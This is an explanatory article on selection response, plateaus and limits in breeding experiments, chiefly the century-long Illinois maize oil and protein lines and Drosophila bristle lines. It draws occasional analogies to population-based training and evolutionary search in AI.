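# Limits and plateaus of iterated selection: what breeding experiments predict for evolutionary and population-based AI training

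## How selection works in breeding and in AI training

Iterated selection improves a population in rounds. Someone scores every member, keeps the best, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats the process with the copies. Breeders have used it on maize, fruit flies, mice and farm animals, in some cases for a century. AI developers now use it on neural networks, computer programs and the prompts that instruct language models. They don't need to understand why the best members are best, but they also can't tell from the procedure when it will stop working. Some maize and mouse lines have kept responding for about a hundred generations, while the winning times of the Kentucky Derby have hardly improved since about 1950, despite the effort put into breeding racehorses. The geneticist William Hill describes both records in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic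 improvement* (2008). He offers four possible explanations for the lack of improvement in the horses and calls even the favourite among them weak.

In AI, iterated selection takes two main forms. Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks at once. At intervals it compares their scores, replaces the weak networks with copies of the strong ones, and changes the copies' training settings, such as the learning rate. Evolutionary search works on programs, prompts or AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps). It keeps a pool of candidates, alters the promising ones (often using a language model), scores the results, and adds the good ones to the pool. Most of the vocabulary comes from breeding, which has a longer record and older theory.

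### The breeder's equation

Animals in a herd or plants in a field differ in any trait a breeder might measure. Some of this variation comes from genes, and the rest comes from food, weather, luck and measurement error. Additive genetic variance is the part of the genetic variation that offspring inherit predictably from each parent, because each gene variant adds its own small amount regardless of which others are present. Other genetic effects depend on particular combinations of variants, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Heritability (h²) is the additive variance as a share of all the measured variance. Hill (2012), in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, gives a typical heritability of about 25% for the growth rate of young animals, with higher values for mature size and lower ones for reproductive rate.

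The selection differential, S, is the distance between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The response to selection, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next that selection causes. The breeder's equation connects them:

R = h²S

Dividing S by the standard deviation of the trait, σ, gives the selection intensity, i, which allows comparisons between traits with different spreads. The equation then becomes R = i h² σ.

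For example, a breeder might keep the top 20% of a population for a trait with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 20% average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in Walsh's 2023 lecture notes, *Short-Term Selection Response*, so S is 14. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 4.2, so the parents average 114 and their offspring average 104.2. The other 9.8 points of the parents' advantage came from good conditions, luck and gene combinations that parents do not pass on intact.

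Keeping fewer parents raises the response, though with diminishing returns. For the same trait, Walsh's intensities give:

| Share kept | i | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 26.7 | 8.0 |

If a breeder selects the top 1% of a population instead of the top 20%, one-twentieth as many parents remain, and the response to selection slightly less than doubles.

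The equation follows from plotting each offspring's score against the average score of its two parents. The slope of the line through the points is h², so parents who average S above the population mean have offspring who average h²S above it. This requires the line to be straight. If it curves, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter from Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch's textbook, treats the equation as an approximation to more general results, including the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a trait's average into a selection part and a transmission part.

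Small responses add up quickly. In an exercise by Walsh, a breeder keeps the top 5% each generation for a trait with a heritability of 0.25. The average moves by about half a standard deviation per generation, so after ten generations it has moved five standard deviations, further out than almost any member of the starting population. This assumes that h² and σ stay constant, which is reasonable for a while if very many genes each have a tiny effect. Over longer periods the variance changes in ways that *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls extremely difficult to predict. Breeders therefore also divide the R they got by the S they applied to find the realised heritability, which *Selection Response* (Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, 2023) derives from the same formula.

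Selection among clones is relevant to AI because a network copied in PBT takes its weights from a single parent, much as a clone takes its genome. A clone inherits the whole genome, including its combinations of genes, so the response to selection in the first generation is at least as large as in a sexual population with the same variance. But selection soon leaves only a few types of clone, and only mutation can make new ones, whereas sexual populations keep reshuffling their genes. In PBT, the alteration step has to supply the variety that reshuffling supplies in a herd.

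### Traits that nobody scored

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, open with the remark that selection on one character "almost always leads to changes in others". Geneticists call such a change a correlated response. If the breeder selects on trait X, the expected change in trait Y per generation is

i · hX · hY · rA · σY

where hX and hY are the square roots of the two heritabilities and σY is the standard deviation of Y. The remaining term, rA, is the genetic correlation: how closely the inherited value of an animal for X tracks its inherited value for Y. Suppose that Y also has a heritability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 10, and that rA is −0.4. Then hX times hY is 0.3, and the formula gives 1.40 × 0.3 × (−0.4) × 10, or about −1.7. The breeder gains 4.2 points a generation on the scored trait and loses 1.7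 on one that may not even be in the records.

A genetic correlation between two traits can arise because the same genes affect both, or because variants for the two traits happen to be inherited together. In the second case, the correlation fades as reproduction separates the variants. An ordinary correlation between measurements is a poor guide to either kind of genetic correlation. In an example from Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, parents chosen for X are also 5 units above average on Y, which has a heritability of 0.3. Y may rise, fall or stay the same in the next generation, because the parents' advantage in Y could come entirely from a good environment that favoured both traits. Multiplying 5 by 0.3 to forecast a rise of 1.5 is therefore unreliable.

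Traits that used to change together can also stop doing so, which is called trait decoupling. In AI training, the pair to monitor is a score and the ability its designers wanted it to measure.

### How variation runs down

Selection reduces the variation it depends on. A favoured variant spreads until every member of the population carries it, and then it no longer contributes to differences between members. Chance also removes variants, because some parents happen to leave more offspring than others. This process, called drift, can remove useful variants as well as useless ones, and it is stronger in small populations.

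How fast a population loses variation by chance depends on its effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Ne is usually smaller than the head count. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was about a tenth of the head count in laboratory populations of one roundworm species, and that stronger selection lowers it further. A breeder who moves to selecting only the top hundredth therefore gets a faster response but loses variation that later generations could have used. Some mouse breeders instead take the best male and female from every family, which doubles Ne. Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), who used this scheme in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, expect it to give a slower but eventually larger response.

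Mutation adds new heritable variation, at a rate that Hill puts at around 0.1% of heritability per generation. The geneticist Alan Robertson's theory of selection limits deals with how far selection can change a population using the variation it starts with. AI researchers use the term "diversity collapse" for a similar loss of variation, in which a population comes to descend from, or resemble, a few members.

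### Why a response stops

A plateau is a period in which selection continues but the average stops moving, whatever the cause. A selection limit is a plateau that continued selection in the same population and conditions does not break. There are at least six candidate causes:

- Selection and drift have used up the additive variance, so that R is zero however large S is.
- Natural selection pulls the other way, because the members with the best scores die earlier or leave fewer offspring.
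- The trait has reached a physical bound, as in maize selected for low oil, where the kernel cannot contain less than 0%.
- The conditions hide the differences, for instance when a poor diet keeps animals with genes for large size as small as the rest.
- The score combines components that trade off, such as speed and time spent running in mice selected for distance, so that a gain in one costs a loss in the other.
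- Measurement noise swamps the real differences, and the breeder keeps lucky members in place of good ones.

When natural selection works against the breeder, the response to selection shrinks. A breeder who doesn't count each parent's offspring can easily mistake this for lost heritability. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example of five parents with an average score of 37 in a population that averages 30. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder expects a response of 2.1. But the parent that scored 45 leaves one offspring, while those that scored 33 and 32 leave five each. Weighting the parents by their number of offspring cuts the selection differential from 7 to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41.

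Noise tends to slow a response before stopping it. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, the additive variance is 30 and the remaining variance is 70. Doubling the remaining variance to 140, while still keeping the top 20%, lowers R from 4.2 to about 3.2. Fluctuations between generations can still hide a weak response.

Measuring each candidate repeatedly makes selection more accurate, but fewer candidates can be measured with the same effort. In the textbook chapter's example, a breeder can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once gives a selection intensity of 1.75, compared with 0.79 for measuring 100 animals five times. If repeated measurements of one animal correlate at 0.2, averaging them makes selection about 1.67 times as accurate, but the response is still a quarter lower than with single measurements. Sometimes candidates can be compared more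 fairly without extra measurements. Selecting single maize plants for yield had achieved very little because differences in growing conditions obscured differences between plants. Gardner, who published the method in 1961, chose the best plants within each block of a field and gained about 4% a year.

### Telling the causes apart

Any of the six causes could produce a plateau, so breeders need comparisons to tell them apart. The basic comparison is with a control line, a population kept in the same conditions without selection. Hill cites a trial that raised broiler chickens from 2001 beside a control strain founded in 1957. On the modern diet, the 2001 males weighed 2,903 grams at 42 days and the control males weighed 641. On a 1957 diet, they weighed 2,271 and 591 grams, so most of the difference came from the birds rather than the diet. Controls can mislead, however, because they drift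 genetically if they are small, they may suit old conditions better than new ones, and natural selection continues in them. Hill describes a long-running dispute over whether selected stock had improved or the controls had got worse.

Replicate lines help separate the effects of selection from those of chance. Drift changes each line at random, while selection pushes them all in the same direction, so a change that every line shares probably comes from selection. In simulations by Teotónio and colleagues, detecting selection reliably required a moderate to high number of replicate populations and large samples from each. *Limits to Behavioral Evolution* (Careau, Wolak and colleagues, 2013) compared four lines of mice selected for wheel running with the average of four control lines, and found that both the timing and the height of the plateau differed between the selected lines.

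Another test is to relax selection and let the population breed at random. If the average moves back toward its starting value, natural selection may have been working against the breeder. But this can also happen without natural selection, because part of a response can rest on favourable combinations of genes, and Walsh shows that this part decays once selection ends.

Reversed selection is a more direct test. If the breeder starts choosing the worst scorers and the average falls promptly, heritable variation was still there. According to *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment*, reversal experiments indicate that traits which have stopped responding often retain a good deal of genetic variation, though not necessarily additive variation. A successful reversal rules out complete exhaustion of genetic variation, but it does not prove that any of the remaining variation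 could have raised the average further, and it cannot rule out a physical limit. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (2024) considers the possibility that the running mice had reached such a limit and no longer needed every favourable variant to stay there.

A breeder can test whether conditions are hiding differences by changing those conditions. In *Long term selection for four-week body weight in Japanese quail*, Marks (1977) selected one line of quail on an adequate diet and another on a low-protein diet containing thiouracil, a drug that suppresses the thyroid. Marks then moved offshoots of the second line to diets that removed one of the two handicaps. *Selection limits*, a page from a Dutch teaching text on animal breeding published by Groen Kennisnet, describes the results as a plateau at around generation 25 that better feed removed. Hill,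 who had data from 97 generations, describes both main lines as responding throughout, almost in a straight line after the first 20 or so. Whether a line appears to have reached a plateau evidently depends on how many generations the record covers.

Crossing replicate lines tests for variants lost by drift. Two lines will usually have lost different variants, so their hybrids should recover some of what each parent lacks. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bult and Lynch on mice selected for building large or small nests. The lines reached limits at around generation 20. Bult and Lynch crossed them at generation 46, and all four hybrid lines passed the old limits after about eight to ten generations of renewed selection. The test needs these extra generations because first-generation hybrids often outperform their parents simply by masking harmful variants. When Hiramatsu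 and colleagues crossed two lines of running mice, the first hybrids ran further than the average of the parent lines, but the lead faded over nine more generations of selection and the limit remained.

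## The Illinois maize lines: a century of response to selection

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, an agronomist at the University of Illinois, began selecting maize for the chemical composition of its kernels. His successors continued the selection for more than a century, and *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) calls the project the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. All the lines descend from one variety, Burr's White, whose plants pollinate one another freely.

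Hopkins could select on chemistry because the kernels of one ear have nearly the same composition, while ears of the same variety differ widely. A chemist could therefore analyse a few rows of kernels, and the breeder could plant the rest of the ear. Smith (1908) reports in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that Hopkins began by analysing 163 ears, which ranged from 8.25% to 13.87% protein and from 3.84% to 6.02% oil. The 24 ears richest in protein founded the high-protein line, and the 12 poorest founded the low-protein line. Hopkins founded a high-oil and a low-oil line in the same way. Each line grew in its own isolated plot. From then on the breeders grew one generation a year and kept about one ear in five, at first from 120 analysed ears per line and later from 60. Because they also cared about yield, after the earliest years they considered only ears from the most productive rows.

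Weather could easily have obscured the results. In the drought of 1901 the kernels did not fill properly with starch, so the share of protein rose by 1.8 points in the high-protein line and also rose in the low-protein line, to above 10%. The high-protein crop consisted mostly of stunted ears, and only five were fit to plant, so the breeders took the rest of the seed ears from a sister plot. The next season was very wet, and protein fell in both lines. Smith therefore judged progress by the gap between the high and low lines, which shared each year's weather. As a further check, the breeders planted seed from both protein lines in the same hills. In 1899 they compared 137 pairs of ears grown side by side, and the ear from high-protein seed contained more protein in all but ten pairs.

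After 48 generations the breeders started an offshoot from each line and selected it in the opposite direction. Seven generations later they took part of the reversed high-oil line and selected it for high oil again, creating a "switchback" line.

### A steady gain from a falling heritability

Burr's White began with about 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein by kernel weight. Dudley's *From Means to QTL* (2007) reports that the high-oil line had reached 22.4% oil by generation 100 and the high-protein line 26.9% protein by generation 99. By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 34 times the standard deviation among Hopkins's original ears, and all four lines lay outside the range found in unselected maize.

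The high-oil line gained 2.2 g/kg per generation over the first nine generations and 1.6 g/kg per generation between generations 59 and 100. Over roughly the same period, its realised heritability fell from 0.50 to 0.08. A breeder looking only at the heritability would have expected the response to almost disappear.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, accounts for the difference. A gain of 2.2 g/kg with a heritability of 0.50 requires a selection differential of 4.4 g/kg, while a gain of 1.6 g/kg with a heritability of 0.08 requires one of 20 g/kg. The breeders were still keeping one ear in five, so the larger differential came from greater variation among the ears. By 1929 Winter, one of Hopkins's successors, had found that the standard deviation among ears was growing in the high lines and shrinking in the low ones. The top fifth of a more variable population lies further above its average,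 so selection can produce a similar gain even when a smaller share of that advantage is inherited.

Heritability is also a ratio, so it can fall without any loss of heritable variation. With a selection intensity of 1.4, the two differentials imply standard deviations of about 3 and 14 g/kg. The total variance would then have risen about twentyfold, from 10 to 200, and the additive variance from about 5 to 16. These figures are rough, partly because the late gain and the late heritability cover slightly different periods. But direct estimates also give no sign that genetic variance was running out. Dudley and Lambert found significant genetic variance in all four lines at generation 65, and no significant difference in that variance between generations 69 and 98 in the high lines.

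The low-oil line's realised heritability also fell from 0.50 to 0.08, but its response fell from 2.1 g/kg per generation to 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ears that contain almost no oil cannot differ much in oil content, so the breeders could apply almost no selection differential.

### The floor under the low lines

Neither low line made any progress after generation 76. Hill puts the final levels at practically 0% oil and about 5% protein, and presumes that 5% is near the minimum for a viable seed. According to a figure in a Macmillan textbook, the breeders ended selection in the low-oil line after its oil content became too low to measure accurately.

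The reversed lines help to distinguish a physical floor from a lack of variation. After two rounds of reversed selection, the offshoots of the high-oil, high-protein and low-protein lines had begun to move, while the offshoot of the low-oil line had hardly changed, though it responded later. In trials covering the last third of the century, all four reversed lines and the switchback line were still moving in the intended direction. So at generation 48 the high lines still had plenty of variation for selection to act on, and the low lines had variation that could take them back up. The low lines could evidently go up but not much further down, which fits a floor better than it fits exhausted variation. But this evidence is indirect, because the offshoots separated from the low lines 28 generations before those lines stopped.

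The high lines have not reached a comparable limit, and oil content in maize can be raised faster than the Illinois breeders raised it. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* describes Beijing High Oil, a Chinese population founded from 12 inbred lines, in which breeders raised oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles of selection. The Illinois high-oil line needed about 60 generations to approach that level.

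### Sixty years of wrong forecasts

The response was not easy to predict, even though its average over the century was steady. Smith noticed that the gap between the high and low lines had stopped widening in the tenth generation for both oil and protein, but thought it would be rash to call this a limit. Two years later Edward East, who had worked on the experiment, fitted curves to the same data and concluded that all four lines would soon level off, but three of them kept responding to selection.

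Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, compared such forecasts with later results. East had made four after 10 generations, Winter four after 28, and Woodworth and colleagues four after 50. All of them extended the trend of past generations, and at least 9 of the 12 forecasts were seriously wrong. The last four all failed within ten generations (changes in percentage points):

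| Line | Forecast for generations 51–60 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 0 | +3.34 |
| Low protein | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| High oil | +1.80 | +0.53 |
| Low oil | 0 | −0.23 |

Two of the lines had plateaus that later ended. The low-protein line hardly changed between generations 7 and 28, then declined fairly steadily until generation 50. The high-protein line rose for nearly 40 generations, stopped, slipped back slightly, and then rose again in the 1950s. Neither plateau was a selection limit, even though the low-protein one lasted about 20 generations.

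Leng also used the breeder's equation to predict each line's next ten generations, repeating this each decade with the standard deviation and realised heritability from the most recent generations. Both inputs kept changing, and of the 24 predictions, 14 were significantly too high, 5 were significantly too low and 5 were reasonably accurate.

A third method worked better. Most of the oil in a maize kernel is in the germ (the embryo), so the oil content depends on how large the germ is and how oily it is. Between generations 6 and 40 the germ in the high-oil line grew from 14% to 21.5% of the kernel, while its oil content rose only from 42% to 47%. In the low-oil line the germ had almost stopped shrinking, and its oil content fell from 30% to 15%. Leng projected the two components separately to generation 60, multiplied them, and added the small amount of oil outside the germ:

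- For the high-oil line, this gave 14.9%. The actual figure was 14.8%, and the breeder's equation gave 17.2%.
- For the low-oil line, it gave 0.65%. The actual figure was 0.77%, and the breeder's equation gave 1.20%.

These are only two cases, and Leng already knew the outcomes, so the forecasts Leng then made are a fairer test. For the low-oil line, Leng reasoned that a maize embryo can survive with about 4 or 5% oil, so the kernel could go down to 0.4 or 0.5%, and reaching that level should take at least 10 to 20 more years. The line's oil content stopped falling about 15 generations later. For the high-oil line, Leng expected a gain of about 1 percentage point per ten generations, with a limit probably above 25%. The actual gain was about 1.6 points per ten generations. Knowing how the plant stored its oil allowed Leng to predict the lower limit well, but it helped less in predicting how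 fast the high-oil line would gain oil.

No one found a similar way to divide protein into components, and Leng saw no basis for predicting the protein lines at all.

### Why the high lines did not run out

The continued response is puzzling because the lines were small. By generation 70 the inbreeding coefficient (the chance that a plant's two copies of a gene descend from the same founding copy) was above 0.8 in every line, which corresponds to an effective population size of 22 or less. Chance alone would have left less than a fifth of the original variation. It should also have removed about half of the remainder between generations 69 and 98, but Dudley and Lambert detected no significant change over that period. Such estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that something was replacing much of the variation that the lines lost.

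Dudley's original explanation, from 1977, was that Burr's White contained very many relevant genes and that the useful variants were mostly rare. He estimated that at least 54 "effective factors" (roughly, genes or blocks of linked genes with equal effects) separated the two oil lines, and raised this to 69 after further progress. The favourable variants for oil would have started at a frequency of around 20 to 25%. If there are 54 factors, each present in two copies, and a quarter of the copies are favourable, an average plant has 27 favourable copies out of 108. A plant with 54 would be six standard deviations above average, so it would practically never occur in a field of Burr's White. Selection can assemble such plants over many generations without new variants. Rare variants also add to the variance as they become more common, which delays its decline.

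Molecular work also points to a large number of genes. In 2004 Laurie and colleagues reported on a cross between the generation-70 oil lines, whose descendants they had allowed to interbreed for ten generations to break up blocks of linked genes. According to Hill's summary, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. This is close to Dudley's figure of 54, but the agreement is weak evidence for either number. When researchers applied similar methods to a cross between the two protein lines, which hardly differ in oil, they found even more regions affecting oil. Dudley concluded that the count depends mainly on how many plants and genetic markers a study uses. The true number is probably higher, since each cross started from only five to seven plants per line.

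Many rare variants can explain a long response, but it is less clear that they can explain one this long in such small populations, because chance would have eliminated many of them in the early generations. The other explanations are therefore about where additional variation might have come from.

#### Better conditions

The clearest case is nitrogen fertiliser, which the breeders began to apply in generation 53. The gain of the high-protein line then rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg per generation, and its realised heritability from 0.07 to 0.12. Dudley and colleagues suggested that plants with genes for high protein had previously lacked the nitrogen to express them, so the breeders could not identify those plants. This would also help explain why the line started rising again after its pause around generation 40 to 50. Some of that rise may have been a direct effect of the fertiliser on every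 plant, because the chemists calculated protein from nitrogen content, but a one-time effect would not keep raising the average year after year. The fertiliser is a good explanation for the renewed response in the high-protein line, but Dudley does not think it necessarily affected oil.

#### Gene interaction

Charles Goodnight argued in 2004 that epistasis, the dependence of a variant's effect on the other variants present, could have sustained the response in Illinois, and Eitan and Soller made the same case for selection experiments in general. A variant may have no effect on oil in Burr's White but a large one in a plant that already has many high-oil variants. As selection changes the genetic background, the variant starts to affect the trait, and the breeder can select on it. In terms of the breeder's equation, variance that depended on particular combinations has become additive variance.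 Carlborg and colleagues found a gene region in chickens that had a major effect on body weight in one genetic background and no effect in another.

In maize, the evidence for interaction between genes comes from crosses between the lines. If gene effects simply add up, hybrids should have an oil content halfway between their parents'. Hybrids of the high-oil and low-oil lines had significantly less oil than this midpoint, while hybrids of the high-oil line and an offshoot of it in which selection had been reversed had more. Dudley argues that low-oil variants masking high-oil ones would explain the shortfalls but not the excess. The pattern is therefore consistent with interaction but doesn't prove it, because masking could work in different directions at different genes.

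Some of the shortfall also arises because the amount of germ oil in a kernel depends on two traits multiplied together, the germ's share of the kernel and the germ's own oil content. In Leng's projections for generation 60, the germ made up 26% of the kernel and was 50% oil in the high line, compared with 7.3% and 6.2% in the low line. Germ oil would therefore average 6.7% of the kernel across the two parents, but would be only 4.7% in a hybrid exactly halfway between them on both traits. Statistically this is gene interaction, but it results from multiplying two ordinary traits and requires no hidden variants.

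Simulations only partly support the idea. Goodnight found that interaction between genes made a steady response last more generations but did not make it faster. In *Family-based selection*, interaction slowed the response, but after 100 generations the simulated populations had reached a similar level with or without it. *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture* describes a model with complex interactions that started slowly but overtook a simpler one by generation 40, as interaction variance turned into additive variance. Yet among the classical models in the same work, the one with purely additive genes gained the most. Interaction can evidently prolong a response, but its presence can't be inferred from the length of the response alone.

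#### New mutations

Bruce Walsh argued in 2004 that the results cannot be explained without mutation. Hill agrees, because so few plants were selected in each generation (typically about 30 by his figure, though only 12 ears in recent decades). Drift alone would have removed much of the original variation, so later gains must have come increasingly from mutations that arose after 1896. At the rate seen in other experiments, mutation would add enough heritable variation to account for much of the continued response.

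Hill objects to the rival explanation because selection also works in populations founded from fully inbred animals. Such a population has no hidden combinations to release, so its response must come from new mutations. Dudley replies that neither Walsh nor Peter Keightley, who reviewed the inbred experiments, considered how interaction affects the response, and that interaction might magnify the effect of a useful mutation. Dudley accepts that mutation probably contributed, but thinks it mattered less than the many original variants and their interactions, and doubts that anyone can separate its effect from that of variation exposed by selection.

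The evidence from inbred populations shows that mutation can sustain a response, but it does not rule out a contribution from existing variation in Illinois, because Burr's White was not inbred. Inbred stocks may also be less uniform than breeders assume. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, selected two commercial inbred maize lines for early and late flowering. The early families were still responding after 16 generations, even though the researchers had found only a few dozen variable markers, and all of that variation had been present at the start. They suggest that a few variants with strong interactions may have kept producing new heritable differences as the genetic background changed. Most of the late families stopped responding after about seven generations, although they still had genetic variation,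 because the latest-flowering plants were not fertile enough to contribute to the next generation.

Comparing the genomes of early and late generations could settle the matter by separating variants already present in 1896 from those that arose later. But when Dudley and colleagues first grew different generations side by side, in work published in 1974, they had no seed from before generation 65. The marker studies that *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* reviews instead test whether selection or chance separated the lines. One study found that chance could largely account for the differences at six genes after 68 cycles. Another identified 49 markers across the genome whose frequencies had changed in a way consistent with selection.

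On present evidence, a large stock of small-effect variants explains the response in the early and middle generations well, and fertiliser explains part of the protein response. The case for mutation as a source of new variation is stronger in the latest generations, because drift must have removed so much of the original variation. It is still unclear how much interaction contributed.

### Changes in starch, oil and yield

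The breeders scored one substance in each line but also measured others. In the high-protein line, protein rose from 228 to 269 g/kg between generations 67 and 99, while starch fell from 327 to 234 g/kg and oil did not change significantly. In the high-oil line, oil rose from 161 to 224 g/kg between generations 65 and 100, while protein rose from 148 to 158 g/kg and starch fell from 435 to 336 g/kg.

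Some loss of starch is unavoidable when protein rises, because the shares of a kernel must add up to the whole. But the high-protein line lost 93 g/kg of starch while gaining only 41 g/kg of protein, more than twice the loss that displacement requires. In crosses between the protein lines, the correlation between starch and protein ranged from −0.82 to −0.96, and more than 80% of the genome regions that affected protein also affected starch. Correlations between protein and oil were mostly small and positive. A breeder could therefore have predicted from the crosses that selecting for protein would reduce starch and leave oil roughly unchanged.

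Correlated changes were not always symmetrical. Oil stayed level in the high-protein line but fell from 47 to 31 g/kg in the low-protein line by generation 70. Dudley reports that over the same period protein rose to about 150 g/kg in both the high-oil and the low-oil line. A genetic correlation alone should have moved protein in opposite directions in these two lines. Inbreeding or changes in growing conditions may have contributed. The protein figure for the low-oil line is also uncertain, because Dudley elsewhere gives only 118 g/kg for the plants of that generation used in crosses.

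The high-protein line also lost yield. Smith noted this after only ten generations, even though the breeders were taking seed from the most productive rows. The same precaution mostly maintained yields in the other three lines. Some effects extended beyond the kernel. AGDAILY reports that researchers at Illinois and the seed company Corteva used plants descended from the protein lines to find a gene, NAC7, that affects how long maize leaves stay green. The breeders had never selected for leaf colour, but it varied enough in a population derived from their lines for the researchers to locate the gene.

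## Fly lines of different sizes: what population size and mutation contribute

The Illinois breeders kept one line for each goal, so they could not compare large and small populations, or distinguish variation present at the start from mutations that arose during the experiment. Researchers can do both with fruit flies, because a generation takes about two weeks and a laboratory can run dozens of lines at once. Several fly experiments tested Alan Robertson's 1960 theory of selection limits.

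### Robertson's limit

The theory follows a single gene variant. In a finite population, a variant eventually either spreads to every member, which geneticists call fixation, or disappears, and drift can eliminate even a useful one. According to Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, the chance of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2·Ne·s·q)) / (1 − e^(−2·Ne·s))

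where q is the variant's starting frequency and s is its selective advantage. The breeder creates this advantage by selecting: s equals i · a/σ, where a is the difference in the trait between animals with two copies of the variant and animals with none. For a given starting frequency, the chance depends only on Ne times s, so a variant with a tenth of the effect needs a population ten times as large to have the same chance.

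For a variant that starts at a frequency of 10%, with a selection intensity of 1.4, the formula gives these chances of fixation:

| Effect of two copies | Ne = 10 | Ne = 50 | Ne = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 26% | 75% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 11% | 17% | 75% |

Without selection, the chance would be 10% in every case. In a population of 50, selection therefore raises the chance only slightly for any single variant with a very small effect. But if thousands of such variants affect the trait, these slight increases can add up to a large change in the trait's average.

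When all the effects are this small, drift alone determines how fast the variation disappears. The population loses a fraction 1/(2Ne) of its additive variance each generation, and the response shrinks in proportion. If the first generation's response is R₁, the total of all responses is

R₁ + R₁(1 − 1/(2Ne)) + R₁(1 − 1/(2Ne))² + … = 2Ne · R₁

This total is Robertson's limit. With an effective size of 50, the response falls by 1% per generation and the total is 100 times the first generation's response. The population achieves half of this total by generation 69, or about 1.4Ne, and 87% by generation 200. These figures assume that gene effects add up. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* gives a half-life of up to 2Ne generations for rare recessive variants, which affect only animals with two copies. It also says that dominance can push the total well above 2Ne ·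 R₁.

Even a small population can therefore respond to selection for a long time. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* describes mice selected for longer shin bones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation and an effective size of 46. They responded steadily for 17 generations, which by Robertson's formula took them about 17% of the way to their limit.

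For many traits, though, 2Ne · R₁ greatly overestimates the limit. Hill and Rasbash consider a trait with a heritability of 0.36 under a selection intensity of 1.67. The first response is 0.6 standard deviations, so the formula gives a limit of 60 standard deviations for an effective population size of 50. But if 200 genes of unequal effect control the trait, and each useful variant starts at a frequency of one half, selection fixes practically all of them and the response ends at about 8 standard deviations, half of it reached within roughly ten generations. A larger population would gain almost nothing more, because drift removes almost none of the useful variants. If many of the useful variants start out rare, a larger population keeps more of them, and each doubling in size raises the limit by about 10%.

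If the half-life of a response is close to 1.4Ne generations, drift was probably the main cause of the lost variation; if it is much shorter, selection probably fixed the variants. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, considers the small-effects version a remarkably good fit to observations and notes that the argument holds even when genes interact. According to a calculation in 2024 lecture notes from ICTS, a centre for theoretical sciences in India, interaction can raise the final total because drift converts some of the interaction variance into additive variance, but probably not by much.

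### Quick gains against final gains

Since R₁ equals i h² σ, Robertson's limit is proportional to Ne times i. A breeder who can score only a fixed number of animals cannot raise both, because keeping a smaller share as parents raises i but lowers Ne. A developer running PBT with a fixed number of networks faces a similar choice.

Suppose a breeder scores 100 animals per generation for the trait used earlier, with a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.3. If the effective size equals the number of parents, the small-effects theory gives these cumulative gains, in points:

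| Share kept | 1 generation | 10 generations | 50 generations | 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 23 | 95 | 152 | 240 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 38 | 121 | 155 | 168 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 40 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Real traits would run out of useful variants long before gaining 240 points, so the order of the rows matters more than the amounts. Keeping five animals gives the best result for about ten generations. Keeping 20 is better for most of the next 90, and keeping 50 is best from shortly after generation 100. Keeping 5% of the animals instead of 50% multiplies the selection intensity by 2.6 but divides the number of parents by ten. *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* (Hill, 1982) gives 50% as the share that maximises Ne times i for a fixed number of animals scored.

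A breeder can avoid this conflict by scoring more animals. Keeping the best 20 of 400 instead of the best 20 of 100 raises the selection intensity without reducing the number of parents, so the theory predicts both a faster response and a higher limit.

### The bristle experiments

In *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, Frankham, Jones and Barker (1968) tested these predictions on flies from a large laboratory strain. They counted the bristles on one segment of the abdomen, where females began with an average of 21.7 and a standard deviation of about 2. Their lines had 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, and they kept the best 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the flies they scored. They also bred unselected controls of each size. Most combinations had two to five replicate lines.

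In three of the combinations they scored the same number of flies, 100 pairs per generation, which makes the trade-off visible. Over the first 12 generations these lines had the following averages, with the response calculated here as S times the realised heritability:

| Pairs kept | Share kept | S (bristles) | Realised heritability | Response per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3.22 | 15.5% | 0.50 |
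| 20 | 20% | 2.53 | 18.0% | 0.46 |
| 40 | 40% | 1.71 | 20.3% | 0.35 |

The most strongly selected lines had still gained the most, but they were already gaining less from each unit of selection differential. Excluding the lines selected at 80%, whose response was too small to distinguish from the fluctuations of the controls, realised heritability averaged 14.6% with 10 pairs, 16.2% with 20 and 18.3% with 40. Population size evidently mattered within a dozen generations, earlier than breeders often assume.

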